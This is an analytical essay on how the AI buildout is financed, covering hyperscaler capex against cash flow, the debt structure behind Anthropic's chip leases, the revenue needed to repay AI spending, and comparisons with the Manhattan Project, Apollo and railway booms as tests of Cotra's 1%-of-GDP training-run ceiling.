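For most of the AI boom, the hyperscalers could build data centres with money from advertising, software and cloud services. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, in the third quarter. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Epoch AI cautioned that its projection only extended these two trends.

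The five companies' capex overtook their cash flow in the third quarter, as Epoch AI had projected. Binance Research put capex for the quarter at $230 billion and cash flow at $199 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). A cryptocurrency exchange's research arm is not an ideal source for this, but a Reuters analysis of company reports also found capex above cash flow, at $556.9 billion against $542.9 billion for January to September, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Subtracting Binance Research's third-quarter figures from the Reuters totals leaves a surplus of about $17 billion for the first half of the year.

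Cash flow grew 29%, faster than in Epoch AI's trend, but capex doubled. The five companies brought in about $122 billion more cash than in the same months of 2025 and spent about $279 billion more on capex, or $2.29 for each extra dollar of cash. Analysts' estimates in July implied $1.57 for 2025 to 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Both ratios cover all capex, because the companies don't consistently report AI spending separately.

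The five companies covered about a quarter of the increase in capex by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. They can't make a similar cut next year because there is little left to cut. They still paid $37 billion in dividends, which they had to cover from reserves, borrowing or new shares because they had no free cash flow. Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares.

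Individual companies differ widely from the average. According to Binance Research, Microsoft is the only one of the five that still pays for its capex out of cash flow. Oracle's capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, up from 47% four years earlier. An equity analyst quoted in Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* expects the four companies other than Oracle to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028. That is about $600 billion more than their businesses generate, so a third of the money would have to come from reserves, new shares or debt.

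Binance Research estimates that companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds by mid-October 2026, around 90% more than in all of 2025.

### How Anthropic borrowed for chips and buildings

Lenders who would gladly finance Alphabet might still refuse a young developer that has only recently begun to earn much. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic overcame this problem. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

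The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. Anthropic never borrows this money itself. The deal works as follows:

1. The parties set up a separate company, AI XPV Platform, whose only business is to own the chips. Anthropic commits to leasing them for five years.
2. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead a group of lenders, including Blackstone and global banks, that commit the $34.5 billion to the new company.
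3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks of chips arrive. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. At each stage, there are roughly enough chips to serve as collateral for the loan so far.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPU systems, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the sale doesn't raise enough, it covers the remaining losses of the lenders it has guaranteed, up to a reported $29 billion.

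The debt has three parts, called tranches, which differ in who gets paid first.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the chips, with room for 1.43 GW of computing equipment. The loans range from $1.3 billion for a site at Abernathy to $5.7 billion for one called Meridian Arc. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents each finished building and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. The project companies use the rent to repay the lenders, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

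Terms differ between the sites. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease. Google can either pay missed rent and take over the lease or pay to end it. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Lenders to Lake Mariner still charge 7.75%, two points more than the A2 lenders charge. Epoch AI suspects the Lake Mariner lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's support, which starts only when the lease starts.

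### What the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% reveals

Lenders in the B tranche charge 2.75 percentage points more than those in A2, for exposure to the same company and the same chips. They do so because they might lose money that the A2 lenders would get back. If the A2 loan were perfectly safe, and B lenders cared only about their average return, the two loans would be equally attractive when:

*(1 − p) × 1.085 + p × recovery = 1.0575*

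Here *p* is the chance that Anthropic stops paying in any given year, and *recovery* is what a B lender then gets back per dollar lent. If B lenders would recover nothing, *p* is 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If they would recover half, *p* is 4.7% a year, or 21% over five years.

The lenders probably think default is less likely than that, because part of the 2.75 points compensates them for taking a risk they can't measure well. But A2 debt also carries some default risk, which raises the estimate. The rates are inconsistent with these lenders expecting Anthropic to fail. They contain almost no information about transformative AI, because lenders earn the same 8.5% whether or not Anthropic builds it.

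Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of the 2.75-point gap between the A2 and B tranches, because A2 also ranks ahead of B for repayment. On the $24 billion A2 tranche, the full gap would come to $660 million a year once the lenders had released all the money.

If Anthropic stopped paying while it still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for 60% of that, the sale would raise $20.7 billion. Even without a guarantee, A1 and A2 lenders would recover 69% of their $30 billion, while B lenders would get nothing. Broadcom would pay the A lenders the remaining 31%, or $9.3 billion. If the racks sold for 90% of the debt, the A lenders would recover everything without Broadcom's help. This is why Epoch AI calls the gap an upper bound on what the guarantee is worth to investors.

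The bound applies only to the interest rate, and the guarantee may matter more for how much investors will lend. They put $4.5 billion into the B tranche without Broadcom's protection. Nobody knows whether they would have lent the full $34.5 billion without it, at 8.5% or any other rate Anthropic could accept. Epoch AI reasonably takes the B tranche as a sign that lenders will accept Anthropic's risk directly, but that tranche is only 13% of the chip financing.

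### Revenue to repay $1 trillion

Lenders and shareholders eventually want their money back from customers. Epoch AI says AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, so it is worth working out what customers would have to pay for one year of it. Spreading the cost evenly over the life of the chips gives:

*yearly payment = capex × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

*revenue needed = (yearly payment + running costs) ÷ share of revenue available for computing*

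Here *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *n* is the number of years the chips last. If investors require 10% and the chips last five years, repaying $1 trillion takes $264 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. A trillion dollars therefore builds about 26 GW of data centres, which cost $24 billion a year to run.

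The table uses 55% as the share of revenue available for computing, an estimate based on Anthropic's third quarter. It also shows 70%, in case salaries and other costs grow more slowly than revenue. All rows use a 10% return.

| Chip life | Revenue needed a year, 55% available | Revenue needed a year, 70% available |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $774 billion | $608 billion |
| 5 years | $523 billion | $411 billion |
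| 6 years | $461 billion | $362 billion |

The required return affects the revenue needed less than chip life does. With five-year chips and 55% of revenue available, a 5% return would require revenue of $463 billion and a 15% return $585 billion. The table somewhat overstates the revenue needed because it treats buildings and power equipment as if they wore out with the chips. If 30% of the capex went into assets that last 15 years, the annual payment with five-year chips would fall from $264 billion to $224 billion.

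Another check is OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers but before the cost of training. It was 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Suppose half of the $288 billion yearly bill for five-year chips goes to serving customers, and that computing is the only cost of serving them. At a 33% margin, yearly revenue would be $215 billion, less than the full $288 billion bill. At 60%, about the middle of the 52–67% that OpenAI expects in future, revenue would be $360 billion, enough to cover the bill and leave $72 billion for everything else.

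The $523 billion in annual revenue needed to pay for a trillion dollars of chips is nearly five times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at their third-quarter rate. But the two companies had only 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and other customers and products have to pay for the rest. If the two used 20% of those chips, they would need $105 billion in revenue a year, about what they earn now, though they also have older chips to pay for.

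If the industry spent $1 trillion on capex every year and chips lasted five years, customers would eventually be paying for five years' worth of capex at once, which would take about $2.6 trillion in revenue a year. That is around 5% of what the world's workers earn. Revenue that high is plausible if AI does a modest part of their work, but not if it mainly helps programmers.

### OpenAI's plan to 2030

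OpenAI's forecasts assume that its revenue will grow enough to pay for its planned compute. In February 2026 it gave investors a compute spending target of about $600 billion, and by July a company presentation had raised this to $856 billion, as Stan reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The Information had reported $665 billion in February, including nearly $440 billion for training.

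CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) gives the rest of the July plan. OpenAI expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 and to total $840 billion over the period, so computing alone would cost more than customers pay. It expects to use up $278 billion of cash over the five years, and the Financial Times reported that the $122 billion raised in March would run out by 2028. Even if the current round brings in $20 billion, OpenAI would still need about $136 billion more, minus any cash it had before March.

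If OpenAI's revenue came in 20% below forecast every year and its costs stayed the same, it would take in $168 billion less and use up $446 billion of cash, 60% more than planned. In practice, fewer customers would also need less computing, but long-term contracts would make it hard for OpenAI to cut its spending to match.

The plan already assumes that spending will grow much more slowly than the 3x a year Epoch AI has measured recently. If the $856 billion includes the $50 billion planned for 2026 and spending grows at a steady rate, it rises about 1.6x a year to roughly $366 billion in 2030. That is still faster than Cotra's 1.41x.

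OpenAI's largest training run took about 6% of its compute spending in 2024. The same share of the $366 billion it plans to spend on compute in 2030 would be $22 billion, well above the roughly $6 billion on Cotra's path for that year. A run at her $305 billion ceiling would take 83% of OpenAI's 2030 compute budget.

### If lenders pull back

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. A financing structure that worked for a company with $9 billion in revenue should work on a larger scale for one with $47 billion, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed that level by May. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $35 billion deal as the first on a platform they designed to support more than 20 GW by 2028 for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Later loans could become larger and cheaper as lenders build up a record of lease payments.

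The same expansion would expose a few suppliers to a great deal of risk. At the price of the first deal, 20 GW of chips would require up to $690 billion of debt. If suppliers guaranteed the same share as Broadcom did, they would be liable for up to about $600 billion. They would have to pay only if developers stopped paying and the chips sold for too little to cover the debt, but these tend to happen together because a slump in demand for AI would reduce both developers' revenue and the resale value of chips. It would also reduce the suppliers' own sales at the same time.

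Investors already treat these risks as linked. On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, shares fell about 7% at Broadcom, which guarantees Anthropic's chips, and about 11% at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* AI shares had also dropped in October on a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than investors believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

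Suppose, for example, that Anthropic has a 10% chance of defaulting within five years and Broadcom a 2% chance of being unable to honour its guarantee. If the two risks were independent, the chance of both happening would be 0.2%. If Anthropic's default usually came with an industry slump that raised Broadcom's chance of failing to 10%, the chance of both would be 1%, five times as high. Lenders who assumed independence would then charge too little, and a single default could make them raise rates on every similar loan. Still, a 7% fall in Broadcom's share price is far less serious than being unable to pay, and one developer's slow quarter doesn't prove that demand for AI has collapsed.

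The damage a lending freeze could do depends on when it happens. The next table extends Epoch AI's two growth rates from the third quarter of 2026. Its last column shows how far the five hyperscalers would have to cut capex if they could spend only their operating cash flow.

| Third quarter of | Capex | Operating cash flow | Cut in capex if outside money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $230 billion | $199 billion | 13% |
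| 2027 | $391 billion | $245 billion | 37% |
| 2028 | $665 billion | $301 billion | 55% |

A freeze in outside funding would have been a minor problem in 2026, since the companies also hold reserves. By 2028, on these trends, outside investors would be paying for more than half of all construction, and losing them would be a severe shock. Borrowing that much would also be hard. The projected gap between capex and cash flow for 2027 alone is almost $600 billion, well above the $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds that companies issued in the first nine and a half months of 2026. If capex could grow only as fast as cash flow, it would rise about 1.23x a year, more slowly than Cotra's path for training runs.

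A funding freeze would affect developers sooner than hyperscalers. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, and both developers have contracts they must honour even if they cannot borrow. But they would keep their existing chips, and data centres with committed funding would keep opening for a year or more. Renting computing would also get cheaper if other customers cut back. A developer could therefore still increase the size of its largest training run for a while by taking chips from experiments, even as its fleet stopped growing.

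The evidence since August supports Epoch AI's conclusion for the next year or so. Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares within weeks of a sharp fall in technology stocks, and lenders have committed money for chips that will arrive through 2027. After that, whether the conclusion holds depends on revenue. If developers' revenue grows as they forecast, lenders have little reason to stop lending. If it stays where OpenAI's was in November, the supply of loans could start to limit training budgets by about 2028, even if the developers' leaders remain as eager to spend.

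## Past megaprojects, investment booms and state funding

If lenders stop funding AI, a government might fund it instead. Cotra based her ceiling of 1% of GDP on two very large government projects: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the moon. Neither cost as much as 1% of GDP in any one year. Railways cost several times that share in a single year, but many companies built them.

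A single training run resembles the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme because one organisation plans it, pays for it and finds out at the end whether it worked. Railway and telecoms booms are more like the AI industry's total capital spending, since many companies spend at once and nobody decides the total. The size of a railway boom is therefore poor evidence that a single run could cost 6% of GDP.

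The shares of GDP in the table also measure different things. The last share in each row is total spending across all years as a share of one year's GDP, so it can be several times the peak-year share.

| | Peak year | Yearly average | Total cost | Who paid | What the payers believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One project:** Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 0.4% | 0.2% | $2.2 billion, or 1% of a year's GDP | US government | Germany might build a bomb first |
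| Apollo, 1960–73 | 0.4% | 0.2% | $19.4 billion, or 2.4% | US government | The Soviet Union might come to dominate space |
| **An industry:** British railways, 1844–53 | 7.3% | about 3% | £180 million, or 30% | Private individuals | New lines would pay 10% a year |
| American railways | about 6% | 2–3% | | Private investors and governments | Traffic would grow quickly |
| US telecoms, late 1990s | 1.0–1.2% | | About $100 billion for long-distance fibre, or 1% | Telecoms companies and their investors | Internet use would fill the new cables |

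Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives the costs and peak-year shares of the two government projects. The other shares for them assume US GDP of $228 billion in 1945 and $813 billion in 1966. For British railways, Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, lists investment and GDP year by year, using GDP figures that scholars worked out long after the 1840s.

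The American railway figures are the least reliable. Alhambra Partners, an investment adviser, gives an average of 2–3% of GDP and a peak approaching 6% between about 1868 and 1873. Advisor Perspectives (2025) and Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, also give 6%, but all three may be repeating the same estimate. A forum commenter, tripletao, looked for the source of a claim that railways had reached 20% of GDP and found an economics paper with much lower figures of 2.5–2.9% for each decade from the 1830s to the 1850s and 4.3% for 1848–54. That paper may be measuring what railways contributed to output rather than what they cost. American railway investment also came in what Ulmer (1954), in *Long Cycles*, called "towering waves", so the peak depends on which wave is measured, and any total depends on the start and end dates chosen.

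### What the largest single projects cost

Epoch AI puts peak spending in the Apollo years at 0.8% of GDP, twice Stine's figure, because it counts all of NASA. According to Stine, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, which would put the whole agency nearer 0.6%. The sources don't quite agree, but both put spending below 1%.

Total costs come closer to Cotra's number. The Manhattan Project cost about 1% of a year's GDP. So did the Panama Canal, which the US government finished in 1914, and the London and Birmingham Railway, which private investors financed in the 1830s, according to Odlyzko. The railway took five years to build, so it cost about 0.2% of GDP a year, the same annual average as the Manhattan Project.

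Cotra's ceiling applies to the final training run, which she expected to account for between a tenth and a half of the project's cost. A run costing 1% of GDP would therefore imply a project costing 2–10% of GDP. The Manhattan Project falls below that range, and Apollo is near the bottom of it. If a project cost the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, its final run would cost 0.1–0.5% of GDP. At Apollo's share, the run would cost 0.24–1.2%. These precedents therefore support a 1% ceiling only if the project is as large as Apollo and more than 40% of its cost goes to the final run.

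### What railway investors got for their money

Private investors have paid much more than this for a whole industry. At the peak of Britain's Railway Mania in 1847, they put £43.9 million into railways, about three quarters of the national government's tax revenue. Nearly all of the money invested came from individuals, whereas in other countries, including the United States, governments helped pay for the lines.

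The investors had some reason for confidence, because the railways of the 1830s had ended up paying more than government bonds (Odlyzko 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). Shareholders in the new lines hoped for 10% a year when government bonds paid about 3%, but dividends on ordinary railway shares averaged about 2.8% between 1849 and 1858.

Britain's new railway lines in the 1840s cost more than expected and attracted less traffic. From 1845 to 1848, the capital invested in British railways grew 2.3-fold, from £88.5 million to £204.4 million, while yearly revenue grew only 1.6-fold, from £6.1 million to £9.8 million. Revenue lagged partly because unfinished lines earned nothing, but revenue per mile of working railway also fell by more than a quarter.

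Railway investment kept rising for two years after share prices peaked in mid-1845 and confidence began to fade. A shareholder might put down a £1 deposit on a £20 share and then owe the rest whenever the company called for it. Companies that had already spent heavily preferred to finish their lines and earn a little rather than abandon them. AI developers' long-term contracts for computing could similarly keep spending up after confidence fades.

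British railway investment grew about 74% a year from 1843 to 1847, close to the recent 70% annual growth in hyperscalers' capex. By 1850, railway investment had fallen by 70%. Telecoms investment also collapsed after its peak in 2000, and Stine found that rapid increases in funding for the Manhattan Project and Apollo were followed by rapid declines. Investment in American railways came closest to staying at a high share of GDP, but only when averaged over time.

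None of these precedents fits the later part of Cotra's path, in which spending reaches 1% of GDP and then grows with the economy until 2100. Her ceiling is easier to defend as a level spending might reach for a few years. This affects predictions of when transformative AI arrives only if the first attempts at that level fail. A government that had spent 1% of GDP on a disappointing run might not pay for another.

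Competition can lead companies to overinvest during a boom. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models companies competing in a market where most of the revenue goes to the winner. In the model, the companies together invest more than the benefits to society justify. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, describes the BIS as warning of a reckoning for AI investment. Overinvestment still makes large training budgets more likely while a race lasts.

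### AI capex beside the earlier booms

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated AI capex at nearly $1 trillion a year, which is about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world GDP. Two other estimates for 2026 are a little lower, at 2–2.5% of US GDP (Alhambra Partners) and 2–3% (the financial historian Ahamed, 2026).

Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, counts only the hyperscalers, whose capex rose from 0.3% of US GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025. Analysts expect it to be roughly 3% in each year from 2027 to 2029. The steady 3% is the part of the forecast with the least support from earlier booms. Slok is chief economist at the investment firm that leads the group of lenders financing Anthropic's chips, so his employer has money at stake.

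By all these estimates for 2026, AI investment has passed the telecoms peak and remains well below the highest railway figures. But the choice of comparison matters, because telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP, while Ahamed notes that all investment in information technology rose from 3% to nearly 5% between 1995 and 2000. Housing investment reached 6.6% in 2005.

Epoch AI's 3% is also worldwide spending divided by US GDP. This may not distort the comparison much, because the boom is almost uniquely American, according to Apricitas. Separately, Advisor Perspectives points out that official US figures for domestic investment leave out spending on imported technology, so they understate what companies pay for AI equipment.

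The industry can evidently raise more than 1% of US GDP in a year, but the largest training run probably receives only 0.05% to 1.8% of AI capex. If capex rose to 7.3% of US GDP, matching the British railway peak, it would total about $2.2 trillion. At the same shares, the largest run would cost $1–40 billion, or at most 0.13% of GDP. Even in a boom bigger than any in American history, the largest run would therefore cost far less than Cotra's ceiling unless developers put a much larger share of their spending into a single run.

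One railway, the London and Birmingham, cost about 22% of what investors put into British railways in the five years to 1838. The same share of $1 trillion in AI capex would be $220 billion, not far below 1% of US GDP. But the London and Birmingham was one of the country's first main lines, and by 1847 yearly investment was four times as high and spread over many more lines. The AI industry of 2026 looks more like the railways of 1847.

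### Are the megaprojects an upper bound?

Hadshar thought that Cotra's use of the Manhattan Project and Apollo gave an upper bound on spending rather than a median. Governments might never organise a national effort of that kind, and without one, a company could spend 1% of GDP on a training run only if wealth became very concentrated. She agreed that the ceiling was unlikely to be higher than 1% of GDP, but her own median guess was lower.

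The two projects are also famous partly because they were so large. Stine compares them with US research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which President Carter called the "moral equivalent of war". At its peak, this research received only 0.1% of GDP. The average peak across all three programmes is 0.3% of GDP, and including government projects that never received funding would lower it.

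Stine thinks the energy programme differed from the Manhattan Project and Apollo in that it had conflicting goals and served private customers, whereas the government itself wanted the bomb and the moon landing. Like the energy programme, AI has mostly private customers. It would look more like the Manhattan Project if a government wanted a specific system for military use and feared a rival would build it first.

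Cotra's forecast depends on the size of the ceiling. If there were a 25% chance of a state project that would pay up to 1% of GDP for a run, and otherwise no one would pay more than 0.2%, the median ceiling would be 0.2% of GDP and the average 0.4%. With Cotra's other inputs, spending would reach the 0.2% ceiling in about 2037, at $69 billion, instead of the 1% ceiling in 2042, at $400 billion.

The usual reply to Hadshar's objection is that countries have spent far more when they thought they had to. According to Tunguz, the US spent 12.3% of GDP on the First World War in 1918 and 37.8% on the Second in 1944. Britain spent £107 million in 1814, near the end of its wars with Napoleon, when its GDP was about £300 million. If leaders believed that AI would decide a comparable struggle, 1% of GDP would be a small amount to spend on it.

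Supporters of the Railway Mania asked why Britain could afford more than £100 million a year to fight Napoleon but not a similar sum for railways 30 years later. They were right that the country could raise a great deal of money, but shareholders still lost heavily.

The share of GDP that a country spends on a war covers soldiers, ships, food and everything else the war requires. Even while the US government was spending more than a third of GDP on the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, its most ambitious weapons project, took about 1% of the federal budget in its peak year.

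The US government might have paid more for the atomic bomb than it did. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project cost 15 times as much over a somewhat longer period. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine describes as a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about the work. Because nobody knew whether uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, the government built plants for both.

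The government would therefore have paid more than the 0.4% that the bomb cost, so the Manhattan Project gives a lower bound on what a government will spend once it is convinced. Hadshar's objection is about how often governments become convinced, which wartime budgets don't show. The typical ceiling may be well below 1%, even if the ceiling in a national emergency is well above it.

### What an AI Manhattan Project could buy

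In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington will become frightened and ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises about scaling and AI's military importance believable but disputes that they lead to a state takeover. A government that thinks AI is vital to defence could instead buy it from private companies, as it buys aircraft.

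The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, made a Manhattan Project-style AI programme its top recommendation in November 2024, and the Department of Energy has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. Neither the recommendation nor the comparisons provide funding, and the largest sums that developers raised in 2026 still came from shareholders, lenders and suppliers. Apricitas reports that China's investment in software and information technology rose about 20% in a year, from a much lower base than in the United States. That figure includes more than state spending, so it doesn't measure what Beijing has committed to AI, but it gives little sign of a national surge on the American scale.

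Government announcements can make state funding for AI training look larger than it is. Only public money for computing adds directly to a training budget, while subsidies for chip factories help years later, if at all. Announced totals may also cover many years. A $500 billion programme spread over ten years would cost about 0.16% of today's US GDP a year, less than half the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

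In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated what a real national project could train. The project would be one that the US government started, that pooled private companies' computing and that spent a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. At 0.4% of GDP, the budget would be about $122 billion a year, and at 0.8%, about $244 billion. Epoch AI used the larger sum for three years:

*training compute = money spent on hardware × FLOP per second per dollar × length of the run × utilisation*

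1. The project spends $732 billion over three years, with 80% of it going to hardware.
2. In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and this improves by 30% a year.
3. All the chips work on one run for 100 days at 40% utilisation. A less precise number format doubles their speed.

This gives about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI also extrapolated Nvidia's sales and found that pooling the chips in the United States would provide around 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Its main estimate is between these two figures: 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, or 500 times the largest training run when the estimate was made.

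Even with this project, one training run would cost less than 1% of GDP. The hardware would cost about $586 billion. If it lasted three years, a 100-day run would use up 9% of its life, so the run's amortised cost would be about $53 billion, or 0.18% of GDP. Extending the run to nine months would raise the cost to $146 billion, or just under 0.5% of GDP.

The federal government would need about $1.2 trillion of hardware to reach Cotra's ceiling with a nine-month run. Buying it over three years would cost 1.7% of GDP a year, roughly four times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The government has spent that share of GDP on research and development before, but never on a single project. The Congressional Budget Office reports that federal spending on all research and development reached almost 2% of GDP in 1964, as the space programme accelerated.

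Epoch AI's estimate suggests that the project's electricity needs would be manageable. The 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. US companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027, and building enough gas-fired capacity for the project might cost $8 billion.

Time seems a more serious obstacle. Developers need to run experiments at intermediate sizes, one after another, before they attempt a run hundreds of times larger than the last one. A project that began at the end of 2026 and took three years to buy its chips would also miss Epoch AI's date by two years.

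Private spending has grown so much that an extra $244 billion a year from a government would raise AI capex of $1 trillion by only about a quarter. A government could make a much larger training run possible, without spending much of its own money, if it could make companies pool their existing chips. The five largest American developers together had 3.5 times as much computing as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that consolidation by itself would multiply the largest project's computing by four or five.

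### Would a government pay less for chips?

A government that controlled most purchases might also force chipmakers to accept lower profits. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Google's TPU v4 could have sold for about 5.5 times its manufacturing cost. If a government got a similar discount on every part of a cluster, its purchasing power would rise as much as it would from almost five years of budget growth at Cotra's pace.

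The saving on a whole cluster would be much smaller because it also needs memory, networking, buildings and power. If chips make up half the cost and their price falls 5.5-fold, the cluster costs about 41% less, and each dollar buys 1.7 times as much computing. Nvidia and its suppliers also use their profits to develop new chips and expand production. A government that took those profits might get cheap chips for a year or two but fewer improvements afterwards.

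A buyer has more bargaining power when few others want the same chips. The government could bargain hard if it pooled all demand, but if it spent $244 billion in a tight market while private developers kept buying, part of the extra money would only raise prices. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate leaves out these price effects.

A government can also get chips without outbidding anyone. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders first, and officials used it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating for materials. If the government prioritized its own chip orders, private developers would wait longer for theirs, so the largest training run could grow while total computing stayed the same.

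A war over Taiwan could make a government far more willing to pay for AI training, but it could also cut off the supply of advanced chips. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too optimistic. In such a war, the US government could approve a budget of 1% of GDP and still be unable to spend most of it on computing.
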